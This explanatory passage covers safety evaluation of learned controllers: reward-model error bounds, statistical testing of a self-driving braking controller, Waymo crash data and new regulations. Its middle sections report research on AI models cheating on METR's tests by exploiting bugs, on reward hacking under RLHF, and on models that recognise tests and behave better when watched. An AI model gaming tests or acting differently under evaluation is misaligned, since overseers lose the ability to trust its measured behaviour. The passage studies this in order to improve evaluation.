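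Fluri and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the data include every state-action pair, the regret is guaranteed to stay below L whenever the average error is below

((1 − γ)/√2) · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest share of any pair in the data) · L.

In the braking example, the first two factors multiply to 1/√2. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.5 requires an average error below 0.00035. With a million state-action pairs, at least one has no more than a millionth of the data, so the same guarantee requires an average error below 0.00000035. The paper shows that this limit can be relaxed by at most a factor of √2.

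Collecting more examples of very late braking would fix this case, but there may be too many bad policies to cover. If 100 of them have no states and actions in common, at least one makes up no more than 1 per cent of any dataset, so no dataset guarantees a safe result when the learned model has an average error of 1 per cent. Fluri and colleagues expect chatbots to face this problem, because harmful answers can be written in many styles and some will be rare in the training data.

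RLHF usually penalises moving away from the original model, but a small average error in the learned reward can still lead to a harmful model. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times. Good answers have a true and learned reward of 1, while the harmful answer has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 3. The average error over the original model's answers is 0.000003. With a penalty weight of 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^((3 − 1)/0.1), or about 485 million, so the trained model gives it 99.8 per cent of the time.

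These worst-case results show that a reward model can have a low average error and still be harmful, but they do not show that training is likely to produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how much the effect explains failures in practice. Even so, an engineer cannot infer from a low test error that the reward model is safe to optimise against.

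### Cheating and the score

A scoring program can have the same weakness as a human or learned judge. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended.

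| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and running more tasks would not make them agree, because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks by permitted means, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. It also counts any cheating that METR misses as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

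METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The choice of figure affects comparisons between models, since 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, METR relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve the published report, but says this did not change its conclusions.

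### Recognising a test

A policy can pass a test for the wrong reason even when every judge scores it correctly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels. A test with the coin in its usual place cannot distinguish this agent from one that looks for the coin.

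A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that during an experimental training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On capability tests, awareness of being in an alignment test stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to mention such tests everywhere. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) explain that this run was part of the training of o3, aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. More recent runs have shown similar increases in reasoning about grading and oversight, which they call metagaming.

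There is good evidence that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

The effect varies, however. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that in many test scenarios misbehaviour stayed frequent or increased even though the model often reasoned about oversight. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical post, casts doubt on whether the published transcripts show metagaming. In experiments on open-weight models, adding or removing remarks about testing had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

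More recently, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition directly by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real-use transcript. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to classify the transcripts, these results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted. The results also depend on the material, since the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

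Counting how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent, but unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Someone who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

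Researchers could instead examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal differences between test prompts and real-use prompts in all six models it examined, but these differences do not establish whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. To label each case, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, but none of the three families of methods they tried did so reliably, even though the model relied on obvious cues.

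A drop in visible awareness is therefore ambiguous. In an OpenAI scenario that tests whether a model falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had stopped verbalising its metagaming. For the same reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour.

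### Results that assume testing changes nothing

Random testing estimates performance in service only if the policy behaves the same way in testing and in service. The 738 episodes needed to estimate an average return and the 299,572 collision-free approaches needed to support a limit of 1 in 100,000 both depend on this assumption.

Suppose a policy never fails when it takes an episode for a test. It does so in a share r of test episodes and, mistakenly, in a share f of service episodes. Its failure rate in service is then

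(1 − f)/(1 − r)

times its failure rate in testing. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the factor is 9, so the collision-free test rules out only service rates above 9 in 100,000. As r approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. More test episodes do not reduce it, and the engineer usually knows neither r nor f. A braking controller need not understand what a test is for this to happen. It is enough that its camera images look different on a test track and that its training made it brake earlier there.

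Directed tests also assume that a policy behaves the same way in testing as in service. Importance weights correct for how often a condition occurs in service, but not for a policy that behaves differently when someone stages the condition, and staged conditions may be easier to recognise as tests. This also makes comparisons between candidates less reliable, because the policy that recognises more tests may look safer than a better one.

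Off-policy evaluation is less vulnerable to a policy that behaves differently when tested, because it uses records from deployment and needs only the probabilities that the new policy would give to the recorded actions. If the engineer feeds the policy the original inputs unaltered, those inputs contain no signs of a test. The proof for the braking filter does not assume that the policy behaves the same in tests and in deployment, since it holds whatever the controller does.

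Evaluators can also inspect a random sample of episodes from deployment. This shows them how the system behaves in actual use, but it finds failures only after they have happened. Leike recommends that highly capable systems always have some chance of being supervised after deployment. OpenAI has examined samples of real traffic for metagaming and confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns, though these counts include only reasoning that the models put into words.

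## Deciding whether to deploy a learned controller

Inspections in service come too late to prevent the first failures, so the operator has to decide before deployment how much evidence is enough and how many people to expose to the controller while more evidence comes in. The engineer should choose the limit before seeing the test results, because an engineer who chooses it afterwards can always find one that the controller meets.

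### The failure, the rate and the conditions

The operator first writes down what counts as a failure and how often it can be allowed to happen. A common mistake is to count a milder event instead because it happens more often. Morton and colleagues list 0.121 disengagements per 1,000 kilometres, in which a test driver takes over from the automation, and 0.70 deaths per 100 million kilometres in ordinary traffic. Disengagements are about 17,000 times as frequent, so a test fleet can soon measure their rate precisely while learning almost nothing about deaths. The mistake can be recognised when a claim is about injuries but all the figures supporting it are about less serious events.

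How a crash is defined can change the result as much as the driving does. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 crashes on American public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the rates use different units. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its own crashed cars has to compare its rate with the 3.3 figure. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 74 per cent worse than them if its rate were compared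 with the 1.9 figure.

The next consideration is the operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the operator wants approval. Engineers tend to test where testing is convenient, and they can detect the resulting mismatch by comparing how often each condition occurs in the test log and in service. Suppose the braking controller collides 0.2 times per 100,000 approaches on dry roads and 3 times on wet ones. Its overall rate would be 0.48 in a city where 10 per cent of approaches are wet, well within the limit of 1, but 1.32 in a city where 40 per cent are wet.

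### Evidence that shares an assumption

The third step is to combine proofs, simulations, directed trials and road tests into one argument, which engineers call a safety case. The usual mistake is to treat pieces of evidence as independent when they depend on the same assumption.

Suppose an engineer sees a 5 per cent chance that the proof of the braking filter does not apply to the real car, and a 5 per cent chance that the simulated results do not. The chance that both mislead is 1 in 400 if the two failures are independent, but close to 5 per cent if the main worry in each case is that the brakes slow the car at less than 8 m/s². The engineer can find such shared assumptions by removing one assumption at a time and checking how much of the argument still holds.

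### Testing further or stopping

The operator also needs a stopping rule before testing starts. The usual mistake is to extend testing after a collision. One sign of this is a final number of tests that appears in no earlier plan. The simplest rule is to fix the number of tests, but Morton and colleagues treat testing as a sequential decision problem and solve it as a separate Markov decision process.

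The state is the pair (K, N), where K is the number of hazardous events and N the number of tests so far. The action is n, the number of tests to run in the next quarter. The manufacturer earns a reward η once it is confident enough that the system is safe, for example 95 per cent sure that the event rate is below the limit. It loses 1 − η for every hazardous event along the way. The method works backwards from the last quarter to find the best n for every state.

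Since n further tests should produce about nK/N events, and the reward can be earned only once, n never exceeds

η/(1 − η) · N/K.

If the confidence gained from testing is worth as much as avoiding 19 events, and two tests so far have produced one event, then the harm from running more than 38 further tests would be expected to outweigh the benefit. At the rate observed so far, 38 tests would produce about 19 events.

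Suppose one test is a block of 100,000 braking approaches, so the limit is one collision per test. A gamma distribution represents the tester's belief. Each collision adds 1 to its parameter α, and each test adds 1 to β. Morton and colleagues use a prior with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, which gives α = 2.5 and β = 5. This prior is equivalent to having seen 2.5 collisions in 500,000 approaches, so before running any tests the tester is already 92 per cent confident that the collision rate is below the limit. Reaching 95 per cent then takes about 54,000 approaches without a collision, or about 203,000 in total if one collision occurs.

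With a less favourable prior, equivalent to one collision in 100,000 approaches, a test with one collision must cover about 374,000 approaches. With no prior, Morton and colleagues' formula requires 300,000, so prior evidence can lengthen a test as well as shorten it. They find that it always lengthens the test when the prior mean exceeds the limit, and sometimes does when the mean is just below the limit and moderately uncertain. Their formula without a prior is also more lenient than the ordinary test described earlier, which requires 474,000 approaches when there is one collision.

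The prior changes the testing policy as well as the number of tests. A manufacturer that has good reason to think its system is safe, or expects it to improve, should keep testing after a poor start that would otherwise justify giving up. Manufacturers who value later rewards as much as immediate ones test in more states but run fewer tests at a time, so that they can stop if the results are bad. Manufacturers should test most when the observed rate is low but still uncertain.

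A manufacturer who has already exceeded the limit and wants to prove safety in a single attempt should usually not test. Morton and colleagues calculate that, for 95 per cent confidence, success would have to be worth at least 1,800 hazardous events to justify testing. That figure is probably too high, because their formula in effect draws a new event rate for every test. For a controller with two collisions in its first test, the formula gives a threshold of 2,048, but the threshold is about 180 if one unknown rate governs all the tests, as it should for an unchanged controller. Nobody could defend either threshold if the events were deaths, but 180 may be reasonable for scrapes on a test track.

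The model has a larger gap for an operator because it penalises collisions during testing but not after release, and it assigns no cost to the tests themselves. A manufacturer can use it to decide how to seek approval, but it doesn't help an operator decide how widely to release a controller that has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its limit.

### After an update or a move

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) notes that every software change undermines the evidence gathered on the road. Suppose an engineer sees a 20 per cent chance that retraining has introduced a fault that puts the braking controller's collision rate just above the limit, and assumes that without the fault it hardly ever collides. Lowering that estimate to 5 per cent takes about 156,000 collision-free approaches with the new version.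 A longer record with the old version doesn't help, because the doubt is about what retraining changed.

Some evidence carries over to the new version, including tests of brakes and sensors that haven't changed and the proof of a safety filter. The engineer can also feed old recordings to the new version. If it makes the same 20 decisions in 99 per cent of the recorded approaches, the old outcomes still hold for those, and new trials can concentrate on the other 1 per cent. Recordings of that 1 per cent are valid only up to the first decision that differs, because after that the car would have been somewhere else.

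A change in conditions needs a different correction. If the new city has the same conditions as the old one but in different proportions, the engineer can reweight the old results, as in the wet-roads example. Reweighting can't correct for snow if the old city had none, because the old results include no driving in snow.

A common mistake is to add up the distance driven by all versions as if one controller had driven it. A sign of this mistake is that nobody can say how far the current version has driven. Waymo pools its releases in its public statistics because, it says, splitting them would leave too little data for each. It says it assesses every new release separately before deployment. The pooled record is therefore mainly evidence about the company's process for building and checking releases, and it supports deploying a new release only if that process still works.

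### Limited release, monitoring and withdrawal

At 30 approaches per car per day, 100 cars make 3,000 approaches daily. A controller exactly at its limit would then collide about once in 33 days, or about once in 3.3 days with 1,000 cars. If an undetected fault made it 100 times as dangerous, the smaller fleet would have 3 collisions a day and the larger one 30. Limiting the fleet leaves more time to notice a fault before many people are hurt, although it does not make the controller itself safer. Operators are tempted to expand after a quiet first month, and a warning sign of this is an expansion plan that sets dates but no required number of approaches.

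Monitoring requires data on exposure as well as crashes. American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drive. IIHS found 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that were probably serious enough for a police report, but could not calculate crash rates for either company because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. IIHS concludes that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

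The operator should decide before release what will trigger withdrawal of the controller. Otherwise, people tend to explain away each collision separately and leave it out of the count. Withdrawal also has to work quickly, because all the cars run the same software. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that international rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to *ADS* (2026) and related entries on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

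### The record of a large driverless fleet

Waymo's driverless service has been open to the public in Phoenix since 2020. The company added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and a small-scale service in Austin followed in 2024. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published crash rates cover crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault.

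| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver of a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 per cent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the increase. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

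IIHS independently checked an earlier part of the record. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. In Austin, their rate of police-reportable crashes was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

Small samples can also make a system look safer than it is. In an early study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 85 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, a figure based on about three crashes. The current figure is based on about 180, and the early estimate has held up well. In Atlanta, Waymo now reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Average drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have none 15 per cent of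 the time.

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and Waymo has driven just under that distance. Their calculation used a national rate that includes freeways, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo also says that it judges whether a release is safe enough beforehand, in its safety case, rather than from these statistics.

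### What regulators require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also record safety data and monitor performance after deployment.

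The rules set no limit comparable to 1 collision in 100,000 approaches. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, explains that they rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. This avoids requiring a number that no test could confirm, but it leaves much to the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs records that in May 2026 the group that drafted the rules still had open questions, including how to treat system updates and how monitoring would work in practice.

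A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the regulation under which countries approve vehicles. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the participating countries object, and it will not enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

The United States relies mainly on action after deployment. The transport department's strategy of September 2026 creates no new binding obligations and continues defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also plans to seek public comment on how to assess automated driving. According to an Office of Management and Budget rulemaking entry, tests are expected to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable".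 Such tests can confirm that a car handles known situations, but they do not measure its failure rate in service, because they are not a random sample of the situations it will meet.

### What waiting costs

Delaying deployment also harms people if the controller is safer than the drivers it would replace. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every 8 days. It also cites a RAND Corporation study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

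A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose human drivers collide twice per 100,000 approaches, while a good controller collides 0.5 times and a bad one 10 times. Releasing the controller immediately then reduces expected collisions if the chance that it is bad is below 16 per cent. But 100 supervised test cars can make 30,000 approaches in ten days. A bad controller has a 5 per cent chance of completing them without a collision, compared with 86 per cent for a good one. If the chance that the controller is bad was initially 16 per cent, a test without collisions lowers it to about 1 per cent.

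Completing the zero-failure test takes another 90 days, which are much less useful than the earlier testing. They mainly rule out a controller slightly above its limit, which would still be about half as dangerous as human drivers. Over the same 90 days, 1,000 cars with a good controller would prevent about 40 collisions.

People who would rather wait can reply that the calculation assumes the rates for good and bad controllers are known. A fault may be far worse in conditions that the test cars never encountered, and it would appear in the whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Passengers and pedestrians may also reasonably demand more of a machine than of the average driver, since that average includes drunk drivers.

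Regulators face the same choice with automatic emergency braking. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to postpone the deadline for a stricter standard. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the deadline for most manufacturers would move from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's preliminary tests found that current systems don't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The delay may lead to more reliable brakes, but in the meantime manufacturers could keep selling cars that don't meet the standard.

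### Two versions of the braking controller

Suppose an operator has two candidate controllers for a self-driving car, C and D. D is a retrained copy of C and uses the same brakes, sensors and safety filter. The road tests took place in the city where the operator wants to start, with supervisors on board. Any intervention by a supervisor counts as a collision unless a reconstruction shows that the car would have stopped in time.

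| Evidence | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Simulated approaches | 1 million, 2 collisions | 5 million, none |
| Staged trials on wet leaves | 3,000, no collisions | 3,000, no collisions |
| Staged trials with unlit trailers | 3,000, no collisions | Not repeated |
| Supervised approaches on the road | 300,000, no collisions | 20,000, no collisions |

Version C's road test justifies a limited release because it meets the limit with 95 per cent confidence, in the right conditions and without relying on the simulator. The operator puts Version C in 100 cars in that city and does not use it in snow. This stage lasts for 330,000 approaches, or 110 days. After any collision, all the cars stop until engineers find the cause. Every collision counts, whatever its cause, and the third ends the release.

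If version C's collision rate is a tenth of the limit, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of being withdrawn. At the limit, the chance is 64 per cent. At ten times the limit, the third collision would come after about ten days of driving. An operator who instead waited until the end of the stage, and withdrew the controller only with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was above the limit, would need to count at least eight collisions. If version C completes the stage with at most two collisions, its whole record covers 630,000 approaches and still meets the limit with 95 per cent confidence. The operator can then expand to 1,000 cars.

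The first two rows of the table do not justify releasing Version D, although it looks better in both. The average return barely reflects collisions, and the simulated approaches cannot reveal a fault that the simulator does not reproduce. On their own, 20,000 clean approaches rule out only collision rates above 15 in 100,000. If the engineer began with a 20 per cent doubt about the retraining, the approaches reduce it only to 17 per cent.

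The operator should therefore repeat the trailer trials and drive version D for another 136,000 supervised approaches, which would take the 100 test cars about 45 days. Version C stays in service in the meantime, so the only harm from waiting is the collisions that version D would have avoided. If version C collides 0.2 times per 100,000 approaches and version D would collide 0.1 times, the expected number of extra collisions during the delay is about 0.14 across the 100 cars in service.
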